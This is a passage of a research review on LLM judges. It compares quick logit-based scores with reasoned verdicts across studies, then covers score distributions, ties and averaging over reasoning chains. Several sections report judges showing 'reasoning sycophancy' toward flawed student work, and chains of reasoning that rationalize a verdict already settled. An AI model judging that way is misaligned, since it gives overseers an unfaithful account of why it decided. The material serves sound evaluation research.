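|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Reasoning raises accuracy on mathematics and code by 19 to 21 points at every judge size. On hard chat, where the worse answer often looks better, the gain grows with the size of the judge. The smallest judge stays below 50% accuracy on both hard chat and safety, with or without reasoning.

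Sampling noise can explain only a small part of the 19-point gap between the quick and reasoned verdicts. The researchers sampled the quick verdict at a temperature of 0.7, which adds noise that a snap score read from the logits doesn't have. But combining several quick verdicts, which took three times the compute, raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by at most 1.6 points in any category.

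On safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning for the two larger judges. The rubrics described a correct refusal and listed which failures to penalise, including refusing a harmless request. With a rubric and no reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter judge reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. Its snap score and reasoned verdict may therefore disagree about safety because the prompt doesn't define what counts as safe, in which case more reasoning won't supply the definition.

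Jayarao and colleagues also counted which mode was right on the same items, which is the figure that matters for disputes. Their counts match the accuracies of the 4-billion-parameter judge, except that in mathematics and code they imply 81.6% without reasoning where the main results have 77.1%. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Category | Only the reasoned verdict right | Only the quick verdict right | Reasoned verdict right when they differ |
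|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.7% of items | 1.8% | 59% |
| Hard chat | 22.5% | 4.0% | 85% |
| Safety | 6.2% | 2.7% | 69% |
| Mathematics and code | 16.6% | 1.7% | 91% |

When this judge's snap score and reasoned verdict disagree on mathematics, the reasoned verdict is right about ten times as often as the snap score. In ordinary chat the two seldom disagree, and when they do, the reasoned verdict is right about 1.5 times as often.

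The pattern also holds beyond English. In 23 languages, reasoning raised the same judge's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, but it again made almost no difference on ordinary chat (94.0% and 93.9%).

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, where half of the pairs test college-level knowledge. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and in some cases it made the judge worse. With reasoning, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion one.

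By the floor above, those accuracies mean that the reasoned verdict was right on at least 57% to 59% of disputed items, depending on the judge. But the quick verdict was sometimes right where the reasoned one was wrong. Otherwise, a program that chose a mode for each item could not have been more accurate than reasoning every time, as it was for a pair of Llama-based judges (80.9% versus 79.9%). Zhang and colleagues also report that always picking the right mode in a dispute helps less as the judges get bigger.

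However, their "non-reasoning" judge was prompted to write a short explanation before its verdict, so the study compares a little visible reasoning with a lot of built-in reasoning. On a mathematics item, a judge that gave only a verdict might well do worse than the "non-reasoning" judge did. The reasoned verdict would then deserve more trust over a true snap score than these figures suggest.

In one case, two judges compared answers to a question that required counting how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The seven multiples of 7 contribute one factor each, and 49 contributes a second, so the count is 8. The non-reasoning judge preferred the answer that missed the extra factor because its explanation was more detailed. The reasoning judge calculated the count, got 8 and chose the other answer.

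In the second case, a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, the non-reasoning judge was right, but on weak grounds. It favored the more detailed answer, which committed to a single option. The reasoning judge wrongly concluded that a different option was correct and marked that answer down. Zhang and colleagues classify such failures as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations, but this one looks more like a factual error about medicine. A judge can check a sum by redoing it, but longer reasoning can't help it check a fact it lacks, which may be why reasoning improved accuracy so little on knowledge questions.

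### Marking an answer with the reference in view

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave each judge a question, the correct answer and a "student" model's solution, and asked whether the student was correct. They tested 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 of which could give both quick and reasoned verdicts. The quick setting allowed ten tokens for a one-word reply, while the reasoned setting allowed up to 8,192 tokens for an explanation followed by a verdict. Both prompts told the judge to ignore the student's steps and consider only the final answer. Each judge made 64,824 judgments per setting, across eight datasets and two students. A program supplied the labels by extracting the student's final answer and comparing it with the correct one.

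On mathematics, quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of the 13 judges. On general tasks (commonsense and common misconceptions), reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13. Laddha and colleagues conclude that which is better depends on the type of task, not on the judge's capability.

Size matters more than that in their own results. On mathematics, quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for all seven judges with more than 3 billion parameters, but for only one of the six smaller judges. The weakest judges seem to need the extra tokens just to carry out the comparison. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43% overall with quick verdicts, worse than guessing, and 66% with reasoning.

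Reasoning has erratic effects on general tasks. The most striking gain was on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the several steps needed to work out a pronoun. That may not fully account for the gain, because the judge already had the right option in its prompt, and Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model of the same family, scored 85.9% on the same items in ten tokens. Reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WinoGrande from 91.6% to 75.5%. For the three best quick judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B), it changed the average over the general datasets by less than one point.

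Those three judges also scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, in both settings. These scores are strangely low and uniform for a task that involves matching one option letter to another. Some of the automatic labels may be wrong, and if so, neither the snap score nor the reasoned verdict could have been much more accurate.

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, was the most accurate judge overall. Its quick verdicts were 89.55% accurate and its reasoned ones 87.17%, a gap of 2.38 points. Laddha and colleagues don't report how often the two verdicts differed. If they differed on 10% of items, the quick verdict was right on 62% of the disputed ones (1/2 + 2.38/20). At 5% disagreement it would be 74%, and at 20%, 56%. It can't be lower than 55%, because the verdicts differ only when one of them is wrong, which happens on at most 23.28% of items.

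The 62% also averages over datasets with very different results. Overall accuracy weights each dataset by its size, and about nine-tenths of Phi-4's gap comes from GSM-Plus, which contains 10,552 altered versions of school mathematics problems. Reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM-Plus from 97.0% to 90.3%, but barely changed it on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it went from 92.1% to 91.9%. Assuming the two verdicts disagree on 10% of items in each dataset, the quick verdict would be right on 83% of disputed items in GSM-Plus and 51% in MATH, so the 62% is a poor guide to disputed competition problems.

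Some of the loss on GSM-Plus seems to come from judges being misled by the student's reasoning. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy there fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it reasoned, with the new errors concentrated on solutions that had partly correct steps and a wrong final answer. The judge went through the steps, found them plausible and accepted the conclusion, although it had been given the correct answer and told to ignore the steps. They call this "reasoning sycophancy" but don't report how many such cases there were, so it is unclear how much of the 10.5-point fall it explains. Wrong reference answers may also contribute, because the labelling program counts it as a mistake when a judge solves the problem correctly and contradicts the reference.

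Other work makes the first explanation plausible. GPT-4 behaved similarly in early tests by Zheng and colleagues, where its reasoning often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answer and 93.6% when it could also read the answering model's chain of reasoning. Its reported error rates imply that only about 36% of the answers were right, and its share of correct judgments fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

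In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, reasoning also helped less when the prompt contained false statements about the topic. Two false statements cut Qwen3-8B's gain from 9.9 points to 2.2 and turned Hunyuan-7B's 13.0-point gain into a 1.1-point loss. A judge's prompt nearly always contains at least one wrong or inferior answer, often a well-argued one. When a reasoned verdict accepts an answer that the snap score rejects, it is worth checking whether the written reasoning tests the answer independently or only repeats its steps and approves them.

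For open-ended grading, where there is no single right answer, SLMJURY offers only a rough comparison between Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training that always reasons at length. On news summaries, plain Phi-4 agreed slightly better with human graders (a rank correlation of 0.52 against 0.48). On 80 conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning agreed far better with the scores of two much larger models (0.57 against 0.21). The small difference in agreement with humans counts for more, because agreement with larger models may reflect similar scoring tendencies as much as good judgment.

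### Why the mathematics results conflict

Qwen3-4B took part in all three studies, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict.

| Study | Correct answer in the prompt? | What the judge wrote without reasoning | Effect of reasoning on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | No | A verdict, with built-in reasoning off | 77.1% → 96.1% on mathematics and code |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | A short explanation, then a verdict | 82.0% → 86.5% overall, with the largest gains in mathematics and code |
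| Laddha and colleagues | Yes | One word | 96.6% → 94.1% on mathematics, averaged over three datasets |

Whether reasoning makes the verdict more accurate depends mainly on whether the prompt includes a reference answer. Without one, the judge has to work out which of two solutions is right, and that can take more steps than the network can complete in a single pass. With one, the judge only has to check whether the student's final answer matches the reference. A single pass is usually enough for that, and a long chain of reasoning mostly adds chances for error.

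Jayarao and colleagues incidentally tested part of this explanation in a condition where they left reasoning off and gave the judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On mathematics and code, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.1% to 85.7%, which closed 45% of the gap to its accuracy with reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B, it closed 41% of the gap. Some of these model-written references were presumably wrong, so answers guaranteed to be correct might have closed more of the gap.

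The room for improvement matters too, since a judge that is already right on 96.6% of items can gain at most 3.4 points, while one at 77.1% can gain almost 23. The studies also differ in format, as the first two compared pairs of answers and the third marked answers one at a time. Nobody has varied the format and the reference separately on the same mathematics problems, so how much each contributes is unknown.

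For a disputed mathematics item, the choice of verdict therefore depends first on whether the judge had a trustworthy reference. If it had none, the evidence strongly favours the reasoned verdict. If it had one and the answer is a single number or option, the quick verdict is more likely to be right, but the dispute hardly needs a judge, because a program can compare the answer with the reference, as one did for the labels in SLMJURY.

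Full written proofs fall between these cases, because a reference proof helps but a correct proof may look quite different from it. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study of mathematics grading, tested judges on two sets of competition solutions that humans had graded. Letting the judge reason freely did not significantly change its performance. Reasoning within a prescribed structure often brought the grades closer to the human ones than grading without reasoning, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. The most reliable method was a single prompt that told the judge to compare the student's solution explicitly with the reference. It was among the three best methods for all five models tested and the best for three of them.

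On this kind of task, there is little reason to prefer a verdict just because the judge reasoned before giving it. Reasoning that compares the solution point by point with the reference deserves more weight than unfocused reasoning.

### Results that measure only consistency

Some of the research cited in favour of reasoning measures whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test that uses no labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, and SAGE computes two figures. The first is the share of pairs on which the verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For example, if a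 judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking fits all three verdicts, so at least one has to change.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges in the test, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. More reasoning improved consistency only slightly. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first worked better, reducing the two kinds of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%.

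These figures don't show which reading is right, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures. Feng and colleagues found that models with good SAGE scores also tended to do well on labeled benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.80 for LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. But that correlation is across thirteen different models, and it doesn't show that making one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

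Jayarao and colleagues measured both quantities for Qwen3-4B, which allows a rough estimate of how they are related. Reasoning raised the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders from 83.4% to 91.3%, and average accuracy over the four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%. A pair on which the judge flips counts as half right. The remaining, stable pairs must therefore have gone from about 85% right to about 93% right. Had their accuracy stayed at 85%, the fall in flips alone would have brought overall accuracy to roughly 82%. About a quarter of the improvement thus came from steadier verdicts and the rest from better ones. (The consistency figures come from a sample of 1,000 items, so this is approximate.)

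In the mathematics-grading study, free reasoning often made the grades less consistent but hardly changed their agreement with human graders. So a reasoned verdict that stays the same when the answers swap places has passed a useful check, but a snap score may be just as stable and favour the other answer.

### How far small open judges are a guide to frontier ones

Every comparison with reasoning fully off used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Today's frontier models are far more capable, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on several of them because their reasoning can't be switched off.

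Among the sizes tested, larger judges did not consistently gain less from reasoning. On mathematics and code without a reference, Qwen3's gain was about as large at 4 billion parameters as at 0.6 billion. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the overall gain was 8.3 points for the smallest judge, 4.5 for the middle one and 5.7 for the largest. Any estimate of a frontier model's gain based on these results would be a guess.

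The closest we have to newer evidence is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tested judges including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. When classifying answers as accurate or not, the judges were right 96.5% of the time at the default level (623 errors) and 96.4% at the low level (644 errors). All the errors fell on two subsets called "nearly agree" and "ambiguous". On the ambiguous items, the low level did slightly better, with 64.5% right against 64.2%. If the two levels disagreed on 2% of all items, the default level would be right on about 53% of those, which is close to chance.

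This suggests that once a capable judge has done some reasoning, more reasoning changes little on tasks of this difficulty. It doesn't test snap scores, because a judge on low effort still reasons. Most of the remaining errors were on items with doubtful labels, where there may be no clearly right verdict.

The finding about mathematics and code is the most likely to carry over to frontier judges, because it depends on how much work an item requires compared with what the model can do in one pass. A stronger judge can settle more items in one pass, so its snap score and reasoned verdict should disagree less often, and on harder problems. Reasoning should help it on those problems as it helped Qwen3. The 91% figure is less likely to carry over, because it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model on one benchmark.

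The results on knowledge are the least likely to carry over to frontier models. Small models gained little from reasoning there, perhaps because they lacked the facts, and a frontier model has far more of them. Reasoning might retrieve a relevant fact that the snap score did not reflect, or it might produce a confident argument for a false memory, as it did for Qwen3 with the tuning fork.

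## What a score distribution holds that a written verdict loses

Reasoning can make a judge worse even when every step is sound. Before it reasons, a judge may spread its probability over several scores, but by the end it usually puts nearly all of it on one. The printed score then doesn't show whether the earlier distribution leaned higher or lower. This loss matters most when a judge grades answers one at a time, because two answers of different quality can easily get the same whole number.

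Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5 and, before any reasoning, gives them these probabilities:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |
| Second answer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |

The two answers have the same modal score, but the second has a mean 0.70 higher. Suppose the judge then reasons about each answer, concludes that both are good with small faults, and puts a probability of 0.99 on 4 each time. If the remaining 0.01 falls on 3 for the first answer and on 5 for the second, the means are 3.99 and 4.01. The gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.02, even if neither chain of reasoning contains a mistake.

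A ranking depends only on which mean is higher, so a gap of 0.02 would be enough to decide it if the gap were reliable. But the gap depends on probabilities of about 0.01, and a slightly different wording of either chain could reverse it.

The two distributions in the table are mirror images, so they have the same spread but lean in opposite directions. If the judge had given both answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, reasoning would have removed just as much doubt without affecting the ranking, because both means would already have been 4.

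### Mean and mode, with and without reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether this loss reduces accuracy. They ran four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench with and without chain-of-thought, and took both the mean and the mode of each distribution. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. They also found that reasoning could collapse the spread of the distributions.

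Both counts are about three-quarters, but the same judges and items recur throughout, so they are weaker evidence than 120 or 40 independent trials would be.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B, grading single answers on RewardBench, show how the two choices interact:

| | Mode | Mean | Advantage of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% | 3.1 points |
| Without reasoning | 72.2% | 79.3% | 7.1 points |

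Dropping the reasoning raised the mode's accuracy by 2.6 points and the mean's by 6.6. The mode depends only on the most likely score, so its gain suggests that reasoning had moved some grades to the wrong number. The mean gained another 4 points because it also uses the spread of the distribution, which reasoning had reduced. Lost spread therefore seems to account for more than half of the accuracy that the mean lost to reasoning in this case.

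Most of the mean's advantage presumably comes from breaking ties. If a tie counts as half right, and the mean and the mode agree on all other pairs, then

gain from using the mean = t × (a − 1/2)

where t is the share of pairs that tie by the mode and a is the mean's accuracy on those pairs. Suppose 30% of pairs tie. A gain of 7.1 points then implies that the mean picks the better answer on 74% of them, and a gain of 3.1 points implies 60%. On this assumption, the small remainders left after reasoning still carry some information, but much less than the snap distribution.

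The lower bound from the previous section also applies here, because means rarely tie. Llama's error rate was 20.7% with the snap mean and 27.3% with the reasoned mean, so when the two favoured different answers, the snap mean was right at least 57% of the time. If they disagreed on 20% of pairs, the snap mean was right on about two-thirds of those pairs.

This is consistent with the results for Qwen3, whose reasoned verdicts were clearly better on the same benchmark, because the Qwen3 judges saw both answers together and picked one. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that reasoning improved accuracy when their small judges picked directly between two answers. A small model may struggle to compare two long texts in a single pass, so reasoning helps it more in this format. Reasoning also sacrifices less information here, because a choice between A and B has no intermediate scores to average.

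The format of the judgment affects whether the snap score or the reasoned verdict deserves more trust. When a judge grades two responses separately, the grades it gives before reasoning may rank them better than the grades it writes afterwards. This advantage disappears if the judge is small and picks the winner directly.

All four judges in the study date from 2024, and models available in late 2026 that are trained to reason at length might produce better grades than a 2024 model that merely follows an instruction to explain itself. Wang, Zhang and Choi also used only one chain-of-thought prompt. They did not average over several chains, so part of the loss they attribute to reasoning could be due to random variation in a single chain.

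Part of the finding holds for newer models. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for judges that reason before every rating, the distribution over verdicts is sharply peaked once the reasoning is written. This confirms the collapse but not the loss of accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of mean and mode, with and without reasoning, on a current frontier judge.

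### How often written grades tie

Ties between written scores are common enough to matter. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open judges grade two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges wrote feedback before giving a whole-number score, so these were reasoned verdicts. The researchers calculated agreement with GPT-4 twice, counting ties first as wrong and then as right, and the difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

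On a five-point scale, Llama-3-70B agreed with GPT-4 on 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% if ties count as agreement, so 42.5% of pairs tied. When it did separate the two answers, it agreed with GPT-4 about 87% of the time, so its main weakness was how often it gave both the same grade. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%, but agreement on the remaining pairs fell to 84%, presumably because the newly separated pairs were harder. Qwen2.5-70B and InternLM2.5-20B tied even more often on the five-point scale, on 51.8% and 69% of pairs respectively.

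Grades also bunched near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5-70B gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. Most answers look good when a judge sees them alone, so only two or three grades are left to distinguish them.

Girrbach and colleagues then compared these written grades with two kinds of snap score. One was the probability-weighted mean on a scale from 0 to 10, from a prompt that asked for the rating only. The other was the probability of "yes" when the prompt asked whether the answer was good. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten benchmarks of answer pairs, with tied grades broken at random:

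| Judge | Written grade after feedback, 10 points | Snap mean, 0 to 10 | Snap probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Selene-1-70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 71% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 57% | 80% |

For the first three judges, the snap mean is 4 to 6 points more accurate than the written grade, which fits the findings of Wang, Zhang and Choi. For the three Qwen judges, it is 5 to 18 points less accurate. Qwen3-32B's snap mean was right on 39% of JudgeBench pairs, well below chance.

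Girrbach and colleagues attribute such failures to badly calibrated logits. A simpler explanation may be how the models split up numbers. Qwen's tokenizer breaks numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 and Phi-4 have a single token for 10. A Qwen judge about to write "10" therefore first puts its probability on "1", and the calculation would count an excellent answer as a terrible one. This would explain why some results fall below chance and why the same Qwen judges do well with "yes" and "no". A scale that stops at 9 avoids the problem. Anyone using a snap mean should check how the model writes the top score before trusting a disagreement between the mean and the written verdict.

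The table needs a fourth column, with the mean taken after the feedback, to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of using the mean. The prompts differ in other ways too. As printed, the ten-point prompt describes ten levels but asks for a whole number between 1 and 5, which may have put the written grades at a disadvantage.

The distribution helps mainly in deciding which of two similar answers is better. A team that wants to know roughly how good a single answer is would gain little from it. When the researchers correlated the scores with human or GPT-4 ratings of single answers, the snap mean and the ten-point written grade did about equally well for Phi-4 (both 0.59), Llama (0.60 and 0.61) and Selene (0.64 and 0.63).

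### Grades and comparisons that contradict each other

Discarding the score distribution also makes a judge less consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's separate grades for two answers conflicted with its direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B grading on a five-point scale, they conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. Replacing the printed number with G-Eval's probability-weighted score reduced this to 15.77%. The TrustJudge method, which also uses a finer scale and normalises the probabilities, reduced it to 14.89%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the distribution.

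Part of the drop in conflicts comes from how they are counted. Two equal grades count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner, so any method that rarely produces ties removes many conflicts, even if it breaks ties badly. GPT-4o's conflict rate fell less, from 27.95% to 22.60%.

The second kind of inconsistency is a set of comparisons that fits no ranking. A judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, and then prefer A to C. TrustJudge found that most of these inconsistencies came from ties, which evaluators usually record when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Combining the probabilities from both orders instead of recording a tie cut Llama-3.1-70B's rate of inconsistency in sets of five answers from 15.22% to 4.40%, while its agreement with the correct pairwise labels rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%.

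TrustJudge prompts the judge for a short explanation before the verdict, yet some spread survives in the distribution. In one printed example, the judge writes that answer B is "much better" and then gives B a probability of 0.64, A 0.24 and a tie 0.13. The original figures add up to slightly more than 1, so the example may not be raw output. Still, the benefit TrustJudge measured could not have arisen if every distribution had collapsed to a single score.

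How much the score distribution still spreads after reasoning probably depends on how completely the reasoning settles the verdict. After a two-sentence comment on a travel post, the judge could still give a 3 or a 4, but after a long analysis that ends with "so the score is 4", it will almost always give a 4. It is worth looking at a few dozen post-reasoning distributions before discarding them as useless.

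The same team also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its grades and comparisons conflicted on 58.75% of pairs, against 29.73% for the ordinary version. The team suspects that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. The result is a reason to be cautious about using small reasoning models as graders, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two judges have different weights.

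### When the doubt was worth keeping

The spread in a snap score can come from two sources, and the probabilities look the same in both cases. The answer may have mixed merits, so that a 3 and a 4 are both defensible, or the judge may not yet have done the reasoning needed to choose between them.

The earlier problem of counting the factors of 7 is of the second kind. A judge that splits its probability evenly between the answers 7 and 8 does so because it hasn't counted, not because the question is ambiguous. Once it counts correctly, the even split is no longer useful, and putting 0.99 on the right answer is an improvement. This is why reasoning can improve judgments on mathematics and still worsen single grades.

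The TrustJudge results by subject faintly suggest the same division. Averaged over eight subjects and three small judges, its scoring reduced conflicts between grades and comparisons from 23.32% to 20.63%. Mathematics was the only subject in which the plain whole-number grade did best, by a negligible margin (19.41% against 19.55%). In mathematics, taking the mean of the score distribution seems to have recovered little useful information that the whole-number grade lacked.

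For a travel post or a piece of advice, there may be no hidden fact that reasoning could uncover. Human raters often disagree about such texts, and *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains judges to reproduce the distribution of human ratings. By that standard, a judge that gives a probability of 0.40 to a score of 3 and 0.55 to a score of 4 may be correct. If so, a judge that puts 0.99 on 4 overstates how much human raters would agree.

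The change in the distribution sometimes helps to show whether reasoning added information or only rounded the score. If reasoning moves the first answer in the worked example from a mean of 3.65 to a firm 2 because the chain identifies a false claim, the judge has new information that a person can check. If the mode stays at 4 and the chain only lists strengths and weaknesses that were obvious from the start, the reasoning has probably just rounded the score, and the snap mean is the better tie-breaker.

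A tie can also be the right verdict. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave judges 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called equal, showing each pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick a winner, it chose the translation shown first 385 times and the other 287 times. When it could declare a tie, it did so 253 times, and chose the first translation 220 times and the second 199 times. On pairs like these, a tiny difference between two mean scores may reflect only the order of the answers. But written ties are also sensitive to the prompt. Three slightly different prompts produced tie rates of 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% from the same model.

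A reasoning judge's internal activations may still carry uncertainty that its verdict token doesn't show. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes estimating this uncertainty with probes, which are small classifiers trained on those activations. The probes were better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence or estimates from several generations.

### Whether averaging many chains brings it back

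A judge that reasons can still show doubt by ending different chains in different scores. The variance of its score splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a chain + variance between the chains' mean scores

Once a judge model has written out its reasoning, the spread of its score distribution shrinks almost to zero. If the uncertainty now shows up as variation between reasoning chains, sampling many chains and averaging their scores will recover it.

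In the worked example, suppose the chains end in 3, 4 and 5 as often as the snap probabilities predict, and each chain puts nearly all its probability on one score. With one sampled chain per answer, the second answer gets the higher grade 60% of the time, the two tie 34% of the time, and the first gets the higher grade 6% of the time. With ten chains per answer, the second has the higher average more than 99% of the time. The expected gap is again 0.70, but this takes 20 chains of reasoning, while the snap scores gave the same figure from two readings.

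If every chain ends in 4 for both answers, the average is 4 for both, and no number of samples will restore the gap.

Real judges usually fall somewhere between these extremes. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten written grades for each answer at a temperature of 0.7, the most stable judges gave their most common grade only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable only 40% to 50%. Grades therefore vary a good deal between chains, which can't be seen from a single written grade.

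Dadkhahi and colleagues built their method on this variation. Weighting each chain by its probability added little, so they used the counts of votes. Their measure of the margin is

s = ½ × log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

One measure gives 0.09 for a vote of 5 to 4 and 1.15 for a vote of 9 to 0, although a majority vote returns the same verdict for both. A second measure tracks how often the judge declares a tie, and a model fitted to a small labelled set uses the two measures to produce a verdict. On translation and RewardBench 2, this method was more accurate than majority voting and several other ways of combining reasoning chains. The result shows that the spread across chains is informative, but not that it matches the information in the judge's score before reasoning, because none of the alternatives tested was a snap score.

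Averaging also has a ceiling. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, score their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems many times over. For each pair of one right and one wrong solution, they estimated p, the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. The expected error then splits into two terms:

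p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. If p is 0.3, they are 0.09 and 0.21, so most of the error comes from inconsistent rankings that more averaging might correct. With more scores, the ranking of each pair becomes consistent and p approaches 0 or 1. If the judge's average score favours the wrong solution, p approaches 1 and the error becomes entirely bias.

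With more computation, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Some of the early fall in bias may come from ties being broken, since this measure counts ties as errors. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate the trend and estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Scoring several solutions together in one prompt gave less bias than scoring each alone, so changing the format can reduce bias that repeating the same judgment can't.

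The tasks had right and wrong answers and the models judged their own work, so the percentages may not carry over to essays or conversations, but the mechanism should. Averaging scores across reasoning chains removes the random variation between them and leaves the judge's typical reasoned score, which reflects any bias that reasoning consistently adds or removes.

For a disputed pair of single grades, the average also needs a margin of error. With ten chains per answer and the variation in the worked example, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is about 0.26. A gap of 0.70 is then fairly solid, but a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance and isn't enough reason to reject a snap mean that favours the other answer.

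## Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

Averaging over many chains counts the verdicts and ignores the text that leads up to them. But a person who has to settle one disputed item will usually read that text, and a well-argued paragraph is persuasive. In the worked pair, the judge wrote that answer A had an arithmetic error and concluded that B was better. Three questions are still open at that point:

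- Is the reasoning faithful? That is, did the arithmetic error in fact determine the verdict?
- Did writing the reasoning change the verdict, or would the judge have picked B anyway?
- Is B the better answer?

Whether the written reasons produced the verdict is a separate question from whether the verdict is right. The judge may have preferred B for its tidy layout and found the error while looking for something to say. Its reasoning would then be unfaithful, a post-hoc rationalization of a verdict already settled on other grounds, but B may still be better. Faithful reasoning can also end in a wrong verdict. The judge that misremembered how to test vibration with a tuning fork presumably rejected the right answer for the reason it gave.

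Careful reasoning doesn't guarantee a right verdict. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, checked 224 high-school exam answers against a marking scheme before giving each a mark. Depending on the model, 26% to 49% of the marks were at least two points away from the expert's. On a sample of 50 answers, a second human marker's marks never differed from the expert's by that much.

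Faithfulness is the hardest of the three questions to test. *SIFT* (2026) defines a reasoning chain as faithful if the computation it describes causally produces the answer, and notes that nobody can observe this directly. Researchers therefore have to approximate it. Some plant a cue that decides the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Others look inside the model for a verdict that exists before the text begins.

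### Answers that exist before the reasoning

The best-known evidence of early commitment comes from models that answer questions, not from judges. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:", and built a probe to predict the model's final answer from these activations.

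They also tampered with the reasoning on 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In one test they replaced the chain with three dots and made the model answer at once. In another they edited the chain so that it contained a mistake and pointed to the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | AUROC of the probe before reasoning | Answer changed after removing the chain | Answer changed after planting a mistake |
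|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the models hardly needed to reason, yet a flawed chain of reasoning overturned most of their correct answers, so an early answer isn't necessarily final. The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most overall (Gemma 2 9B rose from 65.4% to 89.6%).

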